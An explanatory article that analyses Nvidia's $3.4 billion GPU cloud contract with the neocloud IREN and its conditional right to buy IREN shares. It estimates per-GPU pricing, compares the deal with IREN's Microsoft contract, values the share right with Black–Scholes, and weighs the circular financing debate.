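# Nvidia as a customer of IREN: the $3.4 billion GPU cloud contract and the circular financing debate

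## Nvidia, IREN and the business of renting GPUs

In May 2026 the chip designer Nvidia agreed to rent computing capacity, built from its own chips, from the data center company IREN for five years and about $3.4 billion. On the same day, IREN gave Nvidia a conditional right to buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70 each, or $2.1 billion in all, and the two companies said they intended to deploy up to 5 gigawatts of Nvidia-based infrastructure at IREN's sites over time (Nvidia, 2026). These agreements made Nvidia a customer and a possible shareholder of a company that buys its chips. The deal has therefore become part of a debate about circular financing, in which money or credit from a supplier helps fund purchases from that same supplier.

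### What Nvidia sells and who buys it

Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs, and outside manufacturers make them. GPUs carry out many calculations at the same time. They were once used mainly to draw video game images, and are now used to train and run most AI models. Nvidia also sells the other products needed to join thousands of GPUs into one machine, including network switches, central processors, software and complete racks (cabinets of servers wired to work together). In the quarter it reported in August 2026, data centers accounted for $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue. Data center revenue was up 117% from a year before.

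Companies often buy Nvidia GPUs through intermediaries. In its annual filing for fiscal 2026, under *Segment Information*, Nvidia distinguishes direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. The direct customers include server makers, distributors and system integrators (firms that assemble and install equipment), along with some cloud companies and AI developers. Many server makers are headquartered in Taiwan, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers came ultimately from end customers in the United States and Europe.

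In November 2025, IREN ordered Nvidia GPUs indirectly, through the server maker Dell. It agreed to pay Dell Marketing L.P., an arm of Dell, $5.8 billion for GPUs and related equipment, to be delivered in batches from March 2026, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity*. An IREN subsidiary placed the order, and IREN unconditionally guaranteed payment. Dell was to supply racks of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs and other data center equipment, according to StorageNewsletter's *Dell Technologies AI Infrastructure to Support IREN and Microsoft Collaboration* (2025). IREN rents the machines to Microsoft.

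Nvidia's direct customer in that chain is Dell, or perhaps a manufacturer working for Dell, not IREN. This matters for the circular financing debate because any money that goes from Nvidia to IREN and back may well pass through a third company.

### What a neocloud does

IREN is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out GPUs. *AI data center firm IREN's stock soars after it strikes $2.1B deal* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) described it as following in the footsteps of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out GPUs, but as part of a much wider range of cloud services. They compete with neoclouds for some customers, but they can also be customers themselves. Microsoft is IREN's largest customer, under a five-year contract worth about $9.7 billion.

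A neocloud looks for power and land long before it has tenants, because a large data center needs a grid connection of hundreds of megawatts, and getting one can take years. IREN has secured more than 5 gigawatts across its sites (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), put a further 35 gigawatts in IREN's development pipeline. The 35-gigawatt figure deserves little weight for now, because IREN has not yet signed grid connection agreements for those projects and classes them as speculative.

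Next the neocloud builds a data center or converts an old one. IREN's newest building, Horizon 1 in Childress, Texas, took about 14 months from groundbreaking in June 2025, compared with an industry norm that IREN puts at 18 months. The server maker delivers the GPUs, engineers install and test them, and the customer has to accept the result before revenue starts to build up. The customer then pays for GPU time under a contract that usually runs for several years. The contracts IREN signed in July–September 2026 had an average of more than four years left.

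Almost all of the spending comes before the income. In the fiscal year to June 2026, IREN paid $1.3 billion for computer hardware and $3.0 billion for other property, plant and equipment (*Form 8-K*, 2026). Its AI cloud brought in $128.8 million that year. Lenders, shareholders and customers who paid in advance covered the gap.

The same pattern makes a neocloud's profit margins easy to misread. IREN's AI cloud had a gross margin of 86% in July–September 2026, similar to a software business, but IREN excludes depreciation from its cost of revenue. Depreciation spreads the purchase price of GPUs and buildings, which make up most of a neocloud's spending, over the years they are used. After all costs, the company as a whole lost $263 million that quarter.

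### IREN's move from Bitcoin mining to AI

IREN started in 2018 as Iris Energy, an Australian Bitcoin mining company, and took its present name in 2024. Bitcoin miners run machines around the clock to compete for the right to add entries to the currency's public ledger, and the winners receive new bitcoins. The chips in these machines, called ASICs, can perform only the mining calculation, so they can't be used for AI. An AI data center can reuse much of the rest of a mining site, including the land, the grid connection, the substation and sometimes the building. In remarks published by CFOtech Asia, IREN's co-chief executive listed securing power, developing land and building data centers among the company's core strengths, and said that IREN was moving existing data centers from ASICs to GPUs for "higher-value AI Cloud workloads".

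The table below shows the change in IREN's revenue split. The first row comes from Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Q1 2026 earnings summary*, and the last from EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026). The figures for the two quarters of early 2026 come from IREN's August 2026 filing, and those for October–December 2025 are its full-year totals minus the known quarters.

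| Quarter | AI cloud revenue ($ million) | Bitcoin mining revenue ($ million) | AI share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 7.3 | 232.9 | 3% |
| October–December 2025 | 17.4 | 167.4 | 9% |
| January–March 2026 | 33.6 | 111.2 | 23% |
| April–June 2026 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 51% |
| July–September 2026 | 200 | 28 | 88% |

Within a year, IREN went from a Bitcoin miner with a small AI business to an AI company with a small mining business. Its total revenue fell slightly, from $240 million in July–September 2025 to $228 million in the same quarter of 2026, so the AI business has so far replaced mining income without adding to it. IREN also wrote down its assets by $638.8 million in fiscal 2026, mainly because it was retiring mining machines. The write-down was larger than the $578.2 million it earned from mining that year.

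Much of the latest jump came with a single building, Horizon 1, which IREN delivered to Microsoft in August 2026. IREN's operating capacity more than doubled during the quarter. None of the $200 million comes from the cloud contract with Nvidia, under which IREN (2026) expects service to ramp up from early 2027. That contract is part of the company's backlog, the revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned. 金融界 attributed $9.6 billion of the roughly $20 billion backlog to Microsoft and $3.4 billion, or 17%, to Nvidia. The remaining $7.2 billion or so came from AI developers, frontier laboratories and sales partners.

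### The terms of the trade

A neocloud can rent out its GPUs as bare metal or as a managed service. A bare metal customer gets only the servers and brings its own software and engineers to run them. In a managed service, the neocloud also provides software and staff to schedule the work, watch for faults and support the users. IREN's platform has offered bare metal servers. Three days before the Nvidia deal, IREN announced the $625 million purchase of Mirantis, which makes software for managing data center infrastructure, and by late August it was presenting managed services from Mirantis as a source of extra revenue. The Nvidia contract is for managed services, as SiliconANGLE noted, and a customer would expect to pay more for those than for the machines alone.

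Neoclouds often report their size as ARR, which at IREN stands for annualized run-rate revenue. IREN multiplies the contracted hourly price of the GPUs it has in service by the 8,760 hours in a year, then adds a year's worth of storage and similar charges. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour, one GPU would add $26,280. Because this projects revenue at a single point in time over a full year, IREN warns that the revenue it records may be "materially lower". IREN's operating ARR was $1 billion on August 26, 2026. A quarter of that is $250 million, but AI cloud revenue for July–September was $200 million, presumably in part because Horizon 1 came into service only midway through the quarter.

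IREN also quotes a contracted ARR, which counts GPUs that customers have signed for but that are not yet running. In August 2026 this was $4 billion for the capacity it planned to deliver that year. IREN expects the Microsoft contract to account for about $1.94 billion once all of its GPUs are in service, which is $9.7 billion divided by five years. IREN first aimed to have the full $4 billion operating by the end of December 2026, then moved the date to January 2027 and cautioned that it might be February, citing a customer's design change and the timing of supplier deliveries. EconoTimes spells out ARR as "annual recurring revenue", a term more familiar from software subscriptions. It suggests income that already arrives every year, which IREN's definition does not require.

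Data center companies measure capacity in megawatts, since the power supply limits how many GPUs a site can hold. Gross megawatts measure all the power a site draws, while IT megawatts measure only the power that reaches the computers, excluding cooling and electrical losses. IREN's Childress campus has 750 megawatts of power overall, and its four Horizon buildings will each supply 50 IT megawatts, for a total of 200. The campus also holds other data centers, so the difference is not all overhead. Confusing the two units distorts price comparisons. For example, if a customer pays $500 million a year for a hall that draws 65 megawatts from the grid and delivers 50 to its computers, the annual price is $10 million per IT megawatt but only about $7.7 million per gross megawatt.

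Nearly all the electricity that enters a GPU leaves it as heat, which data centers usually remove with air or liquid cooling. Air cooling uses fans to blow air across the servers. Liquid cooling pipes coolant to metal plates that sit directly on the chips, which removes heat faster and lets engineers pack more GPUs into each rack. IREN built the Horizon halls with liquid cooling for Microsoft's GB300 systems, which hold 72 GPUs to a rack. Its current expansion at Mackenzie, a former mining site in British Columbia, uses air cooling, although IREN plans to add liquid-cooled capacity there in 2027. The Nvidia contract is also for air-cooled GPUs, from the Blackwell generation, which IREN will install in existing data centers at Childress. Mining machines are generally air-cooled too, so their halls need less rebuilding for air-cooled GPUs than for liquid-cooled racks.

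### Dealings between the two companies before May 2026

IREN was already committed to Nvidia's products when the two companies announced their deal. In August 2025 it became a preferred partner in Nvidia's program for companies that sell or rent out its technology. Three months later it signed the Microsoft contract and placed a $5.8 billion order with Dell, both for Nvidia's GB300 chips. By then IREN was planning a fleet of 140,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, according to Quartr. Its AI cloud was earning $7.3 million a quarter at the time.

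In all of these dealings, Nvidia was the supplier, usually indirectly, and IREN's money went to Nvidia. The May 2026 cloud contract instead requires Nvidia to pay IREN.

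## What the cloud contract provides and what Nvidia pays

Under the cloud contract, IREN will run a managed service on Nvidia GPUs that Nvidia's staff will use for internal AI and research work. IREN buys and owns the GPUs, and Nvidia pays about $3.4 billion over five years to use them. A separate agreement gives Nvidia the right to buy IREN shares. The companies have published only an outline of the cloud contract, but IREN has also disclosed what it is paying for the hardware. This information, together with the terms of IREN's other contracts, is enough to estimate what Nvidia pays per GPU and to test whether the price looks inflated.

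### The service and the site

The GPUs will go into existing data centers at Childress that use 60 megawatts, or 8% of the campus's total power, and IREN aims to start bringing them into service in early 2027. Using existing buildings saves time, although IREN still has to convert the halls for GPUs. IREN took about 14 months to build Horizon 1, whereas the planned time between signing the Nvidia contract and first service is only eight to ten months.

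IREN has not said which air-cooled Blackwell models it will install. These GPUs usually come in servers of eight, a more conventional design than the liquid-cooled racks IREN is installing for Microsoft. Kent Draper, IREN's chief commercial officer, said in IREN's *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that the vast majority of customers were looking towards liquid-cooled GPUs over time, and IREN had already decided to convert its whole Canal Flats site in British Columbia to liquid cooling. Nvidia has rented capacity that IREN can supply quickly, though not the type that most of IREN's customers will want for future work.

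Nvidia also chose a managed service, although large customers seldom do and it has plenty of its own software engineers. Draper said on the same call that very large cloud companies and frontier laboratories generally prefer bare metal, while smaller developers and ordinary businesses value having software to manage the machines.

IREN's recent purchase of Mirantis is meant to give it software and staff to help deliver the managed service it promised Nvidia. IREN made that promise before it owned Mirantis. Its May results listed support for the Nvidia contract among the benefits of the pending acquisition, which had closed by late August. According to IREN, Mirantis became one of the first companies with an Nvidia-certified hypervisor on the day of the August call. A hypervisor is a program that runs several separate virtual computers on one physical machine. There is no public breakdown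 of how much of the $3.4 billion pays for the machines and how much pays for software and support.

### Terms the companies have not published

The announcements leave out several terms that a lender or an investor would want to see.

IREN declined on its May earnings call to say how many GPUs the contract covers, so any price per GPU is an estimate.

The companies have also not said whether Nvidia is paying anything in advance. Microsoft agreed to prepay 20% of its contract, about $1.9 billion, which covered roughly a third of the capital cost, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Customers who signed in mid-2026 agreed to prepay 45–55% of the cost of their GPUs. IREN said in May only that it was "advancing GPU financing" for the Nvidia contract's hardware. Any prepayment by Nvidia probably doesn't cover the whole hardware bill, but it could cover a large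 part.

Termination rights determine how firm the $3.4 billion is. If Nvidia could leave after two years for a small fee, the figure would be closer to a maximum than a commitment. IREN includes the full amount in its backlog, which suggests it regards the revenue as secure, but outsiders can't check the exit terms.

It is also unclear what happens if IREN delivers late or the service breaks down. In August, IREN warned investors that delays, interruptions and equipment failures could reduce or postpone payments under its customer contracts, make it liable for service credits (discounts for poor service) or damages, and "give rise to termination rights". It did not say how the Nvidia contract in particular handles each case. IREN also warned that suppliers might raise prices on orders already placed, and that it could not always pass the increase on to customers. It is unclear whether Nvidia,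 which is both the customer and the designer of the chips, would bear any such increase.

The companies have not said whether Nvidia can renew after five years, or at what price. An option to expand seems unlikely. When an analyst asked in August whether IREN gave customers the right to take more capacity later, Draper replied that it had "intentionally strayed away from that historically", because IREN usually valued future capacity more than the customer did.

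### From $3.4 billion to a price per GPU-hour

The $3.4 billion contract averages $680 million a year over five years, or about $11.3 million a year for each of the 60 megawatts. IREN rounds the annual total to $0.7 billion in its ARR figures.

IREN has said that its 50-megawatt site at Prince George, British Columbia, could hold about 20,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about 400 per megawatt. At that density, 60 megawatts would hold about 24,000.

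A second estimate comes from IREN's plan, as of May, to have 480 megawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2026. Microsoft's four halls take up 300 megawatts, which leaves 180 for the roughly 74,000 GPUs that IREN planned to install elsewhere at Childress and in British Columbia. That is about 411 GPUs per megawatt, which implies 24,700 for Nvidia. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Prince George is one of the British Columbia sites, but their agreement suggests that 24,000 is about right if IREN packs the Nvidia halls as densely as its others.

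A year has 8,760 hours, so 24,000 GPUs provide about 210 million GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) a year. Dividing $680 million by that number gives a price of about $3.23 per GPU-hour. The calculation assumes that Nvidia pays for every hour of the year, as IREN's ARR formula does. The price also covers everything else in the contract, including storage, software and support staff, so the price for the machines alone would be lower.

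The estimated price would be $3.53 per GPU-hour with 22,000 GPUs and $2.87 with 27,000.

### What IREN pays for the hardware

On May 19, 2026, twelve days after the Nvidia deal was announced, an IREN subsidiary ordered the equipment from Dell for about $1.6 billion. In its filing, IREN said the GPUs would serve its "previously announced $3.4 billion managed services AI cloud contract", which is the one with Nvidia. IREN guaranteed the subsidiary's payments unconditionally, as it had done with the $5.8 billion order for Microsoft.

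The $1.6 billion also covers servers, storage, networking, other equipment, installation services and warranties, so IREN is paying less than that for the GPUs alone. Nvidia will also receive less than $1.6 billion, since Dell and other suppliers keep some of it. The full cost comes to about $67,000 per GPU for 24,000 GPUs. It would be $59,000 with 27,000 GPUs and $73,000 with 22,000.

IREN has to pay for each batch within 30 days of Dell shipping it. Installation, testing and acceptance come after shipment, so unless Nvidia is prepaying, IREN will owe most of the $1.6 billion before it receives much of the $3.4 billion.

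The rest of the project's capital cost is less certain because IREN has not published a figure for converting the old mining halls. Daniel Roberts, IREN's co-chief executive, said in August that GPUs make up roughly two-thirds of the combined cost of GPUs and a data center. At that ratio, new buildings for $1.6 billion of hardware would cost about $800 million, and converting the halls should cost less. The total capital cost is therefore probably between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion, which leaves $1.0–1.8 billion of Nvidia's payments for running costs, interest and profit.

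Electricity would take up only a small part of that. At a hypothetical price of $40 per megawatt-hour, running 60 megawatts continuously would cost about $21 million a year, or 3% of what Nvidia pays. The larger uncertainties are interest, the cost of software and support staff, and the value of the five-year-old GPUs when the contract ends. IREN keeps the GPUs and could rent them out again if there were still demand.

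### How the price compares with those of other customers

Microsoft signed a five-year contract with IREN in November 2025 and pays about $1.94 billion a year for 200 IT megawatts, or $9.7 million per IT megawatt. Nvidia's rate of $11.3 million appears to be 17% higher.

However, Nvidia's 60 megawatts are probably gross. In the same May announcement, IREN gave its planned capacity for 2027 as 1,210 megawatts, which Roberts described in August as gross. If the 60 megawatts are also gross, the price per IT megawatt is higher than $11.3 million. Roberts also said that IREN allows 300 gross megawatts for Microsoft's 200 IT megawatts, a ratio of 1.5. At that ratio, Nvidia would get 40 IT megawatts and pay $17 million for each. Air-cooled halls may have a different ratio; at 1.25, for example, the price would be about $14 million.

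Dividing each contract's annual price by the cost of its hardware avoids the problem of comparing them by megawatt. Microsoft pays about 33 cents a year for each dollar IREN spends on hardware for its contract ($1.94 billion over $5.8 billion), and Nvidia pays about 43 cents ($680 million over $1.6 billion). Nvidia's contract is better for IREN by this measure, and the real advantage is larger because IREN also had to put up new liquid-cooled buildings for Microsoft.

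The contracts that IREN signed later in 2026 were better still. In August, IREN reported that recent three-year contracts brought in more than $20 million a year per IT megawatt, and that it was negotiating others at about $25 million. It put the payback period of the recent contracts at around two years, which it calculates by dividing the cost of the GPUs and related equipment by annual revenue minus direct costs. The payback periods of the Microsoft and Nvidia contracts can be calculated the same way if direct costs are assumed to be 15% of revenue. This assumption matches the 85% project-level margin that, according to BitcoinMiningStock, IREN was targeting on the Microsoft contract.

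| | Microsoft | Nvidia | Recent three-year contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | May 2026 | Reported August 2026 |
| Length | 5 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Annual price per IT megawatt | $9.7 million | $11.3–17 million (estimate) | More than $20 million |
| Hardware cost | $5.8 billion | $1.6 billion | Not published |
| Payback on hardware | 3.5 years (estimate) | 2.8 years (estimate) | About 2 years |
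| Prepayment | 20% of contract value | Not published | 45–55% of GPU cost |

A managed service probably costs more to run than bare metal. If direct costs were 25% of Nvidia's payments instead of 15%, the payback period would be 3.1 years, still shorter than Microsoft's.

The comparison is rough because these contracts differ in length and hardware. A three-year customer normally pays more per year than a five-year customer, because IREN has less time to recover its costs and then has to find a new customer for used GPUs. At $20 million per IT megawatt a year, a three-year contract brings in $60 million per megawatt, compared with $48.5 million over the five years of the Microsoft contract. Microsoft is renting GB300 systems, which do not do the same amount of computing per megawatt as air-cooled servers.

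Even a large prepayment would have only a small effect on the price. If Nvidia paid half of the $1.6 billion in advance, and IREN credited it evenly against Nvidia's bills over five years, IREN would in effect have an interest-free loan averaging $400 million. At the 6–9% interest IREN reported on its GPU loans in August, that would save it $24–36 million a year, or about 4–5% of what Nvidia pays. The advance would greatly help IREN buy the hardware, but it could not explain the gap between Nvidia's price and either of the other prices.

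Timing probably explains more. IREN said the price of five-year contracts rose by about 70% between November 2025 and August 2026, and the price of three-year contracts by about 125%. A 70% increase would have taken Microsoft's price from $9.7 million to $16.5 million per IT megawatt. If prices had risen steadily, a similar contract would have cost about $14 million per IT megawatt in early May, when Nvidia signed. That is close to the middle of the range estimated for Nvidia.

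### Whether Nvidia is paying too much

If Nvidia were using the cloud contract to pass money to a company that buys its chips, one sign would be a price well above what other customers pay. Nvidia pays more than Microsoft on every measure above, but Microsoft signed its contract six months earlier, and the market was rising fast. Customers who signed after Nvidia paid more than Nvidia did.

A closer benchmark is IREN's estimate for its other GPUs, published in the same announcement as the Nvidia contract. IREN estimated that these roughly 74,000 GPUs, at Childress and in British Columbia, would bring in $1.8 billion a year, or about $2.78 per GPU-hour. Nvidia's estimated rate of $3.23 is 16% higher, a difference of about $96 million a year for 24,000 GPUs. Some or all of the difference may pay for the managed service, and some may reflect newer chips, since the $1.8 billion covers a mix of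 GPU models. That figure also depends on IREN's own assumptions about prices and use. Because the GPU count is uncertain, the gap could be anywhere from 3% to 27%.

The gap then seems to have closed. In July, IREN raised its target for year-end ARR from $3.7 billion to more than $4 billion, and by late August it had signed contracts covering the $4 billion. Subtracting Microsoft's share leaves about $2.06 billion for the other GPUs. If there were still 74,000 of them, they would earn an average of $3.18 per GPU-hour, almost the same as Nvidia's estimated price. IREN may have added GPUs to the plan, in which case the average would be lower.

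So there is no good evidence that Nvidia is overpaying by much. A premium of 10 or 15% over the May 2026 market price is possible, and the published figures are too coarse to rule it out. Most of the market data also comes from IREN, which benefits when investors believe prices are rising and has not published the contracts behind its averages. A competing offer from the same month for a five-year managed service on air-cooled Blackwell GPUs would be a better test, but none is public.

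If IREN's later figures are right, Nvidia made a fairly good deal. It fixed a price for five years, and within four months IREN was asking new customers for considerably more. The benefit to Nvidia depends on whether prices stay high and how useful Blackwell GPUs still are in 2031 and early 2032, when the contract would end.

### Delivery up to December 2026

Nvidia's $700 million of ARR does not count toward IREN's 2026 target because the service was due to start in 2027. In May, IREN reported $3.1 billion of ARR under contract, including Nvidia, and a target of $3.7 billion for the end of 2026, excluding Nvidia. IREN therefore had contracts for about $2.4 billion of its 2026 target. After placing the Dell order, IREN said the Nvidia contract would lift ARR from $3.7 billion to $4.4 billion once the equipment was running.

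On IREN's August call, Roberts counted the two years separately. He said the $4 billion then under contract for 2026 capacity did not include Nvidia's $700 million. Adding it would bring the total to about $4.7 billion.

According to IREN, crews at Childress were by then converting some air-cooled halls and installing GPUs in them at the same time, aiming to finish the 2026 capacity by the end of December. IREN was also converting another 250 megawatts of air-cooled space at the campus for 2027. Nvidia's 60 megawatts are probably among these 250, given the starting date, but IREN has not said which halls it will use or how far along they are.

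IREN's $4 billion target has since slipped into early 2027, as EconoTimes' *Three Brokerages Lower IREN Price Targets After AI Cloud Revenue Jump* (2026) reported in November. The target excludes the Nvidia contract, so the delay does not by itself push back Nvidia's service, but it means IREN may be finishing late 2026 projects just as it needs to bring the first Nvidia GPUs online. The two efforts are likely to share some people and suppliers, particularly at Childress, where IREN is also completing three halls for Microsoft.

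Each month of delay to the Nvidia service would put off about $57 million of IREN's revenue, while Dell's bills would still be due 30 days after shipment. Even if IREN keeps to its schedule, its 2027 revenue from Nvidia will be less than $680 million because the GPUs will come into service in stages. If IREN added them at an even pace from January to June, for example, Nvidia would pay for about $510 million of service that year.

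As of early December 2026 the service had not started, and early 2027 was still the latest date that IREN had given for it.

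## Nvidia's right to buy IREN shares

On the same day as the cloud contract, IREN gave Nvidia the right to buy up to 30 million new IREN shares at $70 each over five years. The contract obliges Nvidia to pay IREN, but IREN receives money from the share right only if Nvidia decides to buy. IREN's shares closed at $56.85 on May 7, 2026, the day of the announcement, and had fallen to about $22 by early November, which left Nvidia no reason to buy at $70.

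### How the right works

The right is in effect a warrant, an option that a company grants on its own new shares. If the right had vested in full and IREN's shares traded at $100, Nvidia could pay $2.1 billion for shares worth $3 billion, and IREN's other shareholders would in effect bear the $900 million difference. If the shares are below $70 when the right expires, Nvidia can let it lapse.

In a note to its May results, IREN described the transaction as a private placement, a sale to a chosen investor instead of the public. It put the gross proceeds at about $2.1 billion "if fully exercised". That figure is only the exercise price of the shares, so there is no visible upfront payment for the right itself, which Nvidia seems to have received as part of the wider deal. The number of shares can change under adjustment terms that the companies have not published. Such terms usually cover share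 splits and similar events.

The right also depends on regulatory and other conditions, which the companies have not listed.

The main known condition is vesting. On IREN's May earnings call, Daniel Roberts said the right vests as IREN installs Nvidia GPUs across its campuses, and fully only at 600,000 GPUs. IREN was aiming for 150,000 by the end of 2026, a quarter of that number. Roberts gave no intermediate milestones. If the right vests evenly, Nvidia gains the right to buy 50 shares for each GPU installed. If it vests in large blocks, Nvidia could wait a long time before it can buy any shares.

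It is also unclear which GPUs count. Roberts's description would cover the GPUs IREN runs for Microsoft and other customers and those it will run for Nvidia, but the agreement may exclude any that IREN installed before May. IREN announced no change to the terms with its August results.

### Whether Nvidia has invested in IREN

Nvidia has an option to invest up to $2.1 billion in IREN, as Quartz reported, but some descriptions of the deal suggest it has already invested the money. SiliconANGLE's headline called it a "$2.1B deal", and Roberts referred on the May call to "the $2.1 billion NVIDIA investment" before explaining the vesting. Earlier the same week, Nvidia had obtained a similar right to buy up to $3.2 billion of shares in the glass and fiber maker Corning.

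The $2,112 million that IREN raised by issuing shares in April–June 2026 almost certainly did not come from Nvidia buying the 30 million shares, although the amount is almost exactly what Nvidia would pay for all of them. Nvidia could not have bought them all before IREN had installed 600,000 GPUs, and IREN had installed far fewer. IREN also paid $26.4 million in offering costs that quarter, which suggests ordinary share sales through banks or brokers.

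Nvidia does not appear to have put any equity money into IREN. IREN did not report any exercise of the right in its August results, and exercising it in November would have meant paying $70 for a share that traded at about $22. Nvidia could own IREN shares that it bought some other way, but neither company mentioned such a holding in the May announcements, and IREN did not mention one in August.

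### The 5-gigawatt partnership

The companies presented the share right as part of a broader partnership. In the joint release, Nvidia (2026) and IREN said they "intend to support deployment" of up to 5 gigawatts of AI infrastructure "over time", following DSX, Nvidia's reference design for large AI data centers. They also plan to work together to offer computing to startups, AI companies and ordinary businesses. They expect IREN's 2-gigawatt Sweetwater campus in Texas to be the flagship site.

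Five gigawatts is about all the power IREN had secured as of May. The companies did not publish a number of GPUs for IREN to buy, a construction schedule or an amount for Nvidia to fund. Nvidia did not promise to rent any of the capacity beyond the 60 megawatts in the cloud contract. In the release, IREN included a standard legal warning that its forward-looking statements were "neither promises nor guarantees".

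On the May call, Roberts said IREN had started building a first phase of 200 IT megawatts at Sweetwater, designed for chips such as Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. The capacity IREN planned for 2027 across all its sites was about a quarter of the 5 gigawatts.

The share right could bring in $2.1 billion, about 2% of the hardware cost of the full 5-gigawatt plan. IREN is paying about $19 million per gross megawatt for the Microsoft hardware and about $27 million for the Nvidia hardware, if Nvidia's 60 megawatts are gross. At those rates, equipping 5 gigawatts would cost roughly $100–130 billion, not counting buildings.

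When an analyst asked how IREN would pay for 5 gigawatts, Roberts said it would not need all the money at once. IREN would reinvest its revenue and raise more money as it built. He mentioned Nvidia's ability to invest as IREN installed GPUs, and added that there were "other support mechanisms being discussed to the extent that we need them". He did not say what these were, and IREN announced none in its August results. Nvidia may therefore support IREN in other ways, but the May agreements do not require it to.

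### What the right was worth in May and November

An option can be valuable even when the share price is below the exercise price, because the shares may rise before it expires. The standard way to value one is the Black–Scholes formula:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the value of the right to buy one share, S is the current share price and K is the exercise price of $70. T is the time left in years, r is the interest rate on safe government debt, and σ is volatility, a measure of how widely the share price swings in a year. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d.

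The estimates here assume a term of five years from May 7, an interest rate of 4% and no dividends, which IREN does not currently pay. They also assume at first that every share vests before the right expires.

Volatility is the most important input and the hardest to choose. According to Google Finance's *IREN Ltd*, the shares ranged from $8.28 to $76.87 in the year to late May 2026. The central estimate uses a volatility of 80%, which is very high for an ordinary company but reasonable for IREN. The table also gives values at 60% and 100%.

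For May 7, d₁ is 0.89 and d₂ is −0.90. The present value of $70 paid in five years is $57.31, so the formula gives $56.85 × 0.813 − $57.31 × 0.184, or about $35.70 per share. For 30 million shares, that comes to $1.07 billion.

| Date (2026) | Share price | Time left | Value at 60% volatility ($ million) | Value at 80% ($ million) | Value at 100% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 7 | $56.85 | 5 years | 845 | 1,070 | 1,255 |
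| After August 27 | About $41 | About 4.7 years | 485 | 670 | 825 |
| Early November | About $22 | 4.5 years | 155 | 265 | 365 |

The price in the middle row comes from Google Finance, which showed the shares trading between $40.50 and $42.18 on some day after IREN published its annual results on August 27. The time left in that row assumes the date was around the start of September. The shares were still at about $62 in late May, so most of the fall came over the summer and autumn. Between May and November, the right lost about three-quarters of its estimated value, while the shares lost about 61%. The rise needed for the shares to reach $70 grew from 23% on May 7 to more than 200% by early November.

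The interest rate makes little difference to the estimates, because a rate one percentage point higher would add about $16 million to the May value. The estimates may be slightly high because Nvidia would be buying newly issued shares, which would divide the company's value among more shares. Correcting for this would lower the estimates by at most 8%.

### How vesting lowers the value

These estimates are best read as upper limits because Nvidia can exercise only the part of the right that has vested. If the right vests evenly and IREN stops at 150,000 GPUs, Nvidia could buy 7.5 million shares. The next table applies the central estimates to that case and to two larger build-outs.

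| GPUs that count by the time the right expires | Shares Nvidia could buy | Value on May 7 ($ million) | Value in early November ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 7.5 million | 270 | 65 |
| 400,000 | 20 million | 715 | 175 |
| 600,000 | 30 million | 1,070 | 265 |

IREN's plans would put it at about the middle row by the end of 2027. In August it was aiming for 0.3 gigawatts of IT capacity in 2026 and 0.8 gigawatts in total by the end of 2027. The 0.8 gigawatts would hold 400,000 GPUs if the later sites fit as many per megawatt as the 2026 ones, or about 340,000 at the density of Microsoft's halls. Newer chips that use more power would reduce the number further. IREN would then have until about May 2031 to install the rest.

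The larger obstacle is money. Going from 150,000 GPUs to 600,000 would cost about $30 billion at the $67,000 per GPU estimated for the Nvidia contract. In early November, IREN's market value was below $9 billion, assuming it had about 394 million shares.

Slow vesting does little harm to Nvidia as long as the right vests before it expires. An option holder normally gains nothing by exercising early if the share pays no dividend, so Nvidia would probably wait anyway. Nvidia would be hurt if IREN installed some of the GPUs too late or not at all.

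The second table probably overstates the loss from incomplete vesting, because it treats the number of GPUs and the share price as unrelated. A high share price would make it easier for IREN to raise money for GPUs, and installing GPUs on time would probably help the share price. If IREN stalls at 150,000 GPUs, its shares may well be below $70, and the unvested part would have been worthless anyway. If the shares reach $150, IREN has more likely installed most of the 600,000. A better estimate would model the two together, but that would require the vesting schedule and a forecast of IREN's construction, and the result would look more precise than it was. The right was probably worth between $500 million and $1 billion in May, and $100–250 million by November.

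### Dilution

IREN had about 394 million shares outstanding after its August results. If Nvidia bought all 30 million shares, it would own 7.1% of the enlarged company. Every existing shareholder's stake would shrink by the same proportion, so a holder of 10% would end up with about 9.3%.

That is modest next to the shares IREN has issued for other reasons. IREN's *Form 10-Q* for the last quarter of 2025 lists 332 million shares on January 30, 2026, so IREN added about 62 million over roughly the next seven months, twice the number Nvidia could buy. Nvidia would also have to pay $70 a share, well above IREN's share price both after the August results and in early November. Nvidia will probably exercise its right only if the shares are worth more than $70, so the cost to other shareholders would come out of a large gain.

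### Why a buyer of chips would give shares to its supplier

Companies more often give equity to customers as a reward for buying. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, granted OpenAI warrants on AMD shares that vest as OpenAI deploys AMD chips. IREN instead gave the right to buy its shares to Nvidia, which designs the GPUs that IREN buys.

The right gives Nvidia a possible profit on top of the sale, but only if IREN installs its chips and the shares rise above $70. On the May call, Roberts described Nvidia as a partner that "wins as we deliver". If the right vests evenly, each GPU carries the right to buy 50 shares. That was worth about $1,800 per GPU on May 7, or 2.7% of the estimated $67,000 hardware cost, and about $440 by early November.

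The right to buy shares gives Nvidia a reason to want IREN to succeed, but probably not a strong one. Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter is about 90 times the May value of the whole right. The right could matter more when Nvidia chooses between neoclouds. If GPUs are scarce enough that Nvidia can sell every one, it earns about the same on each chip whoever buys it, so a financial interest in one buyer might affect its choice. Nvidia also has stakes in some of IREN's competitors, which weakens that effect.

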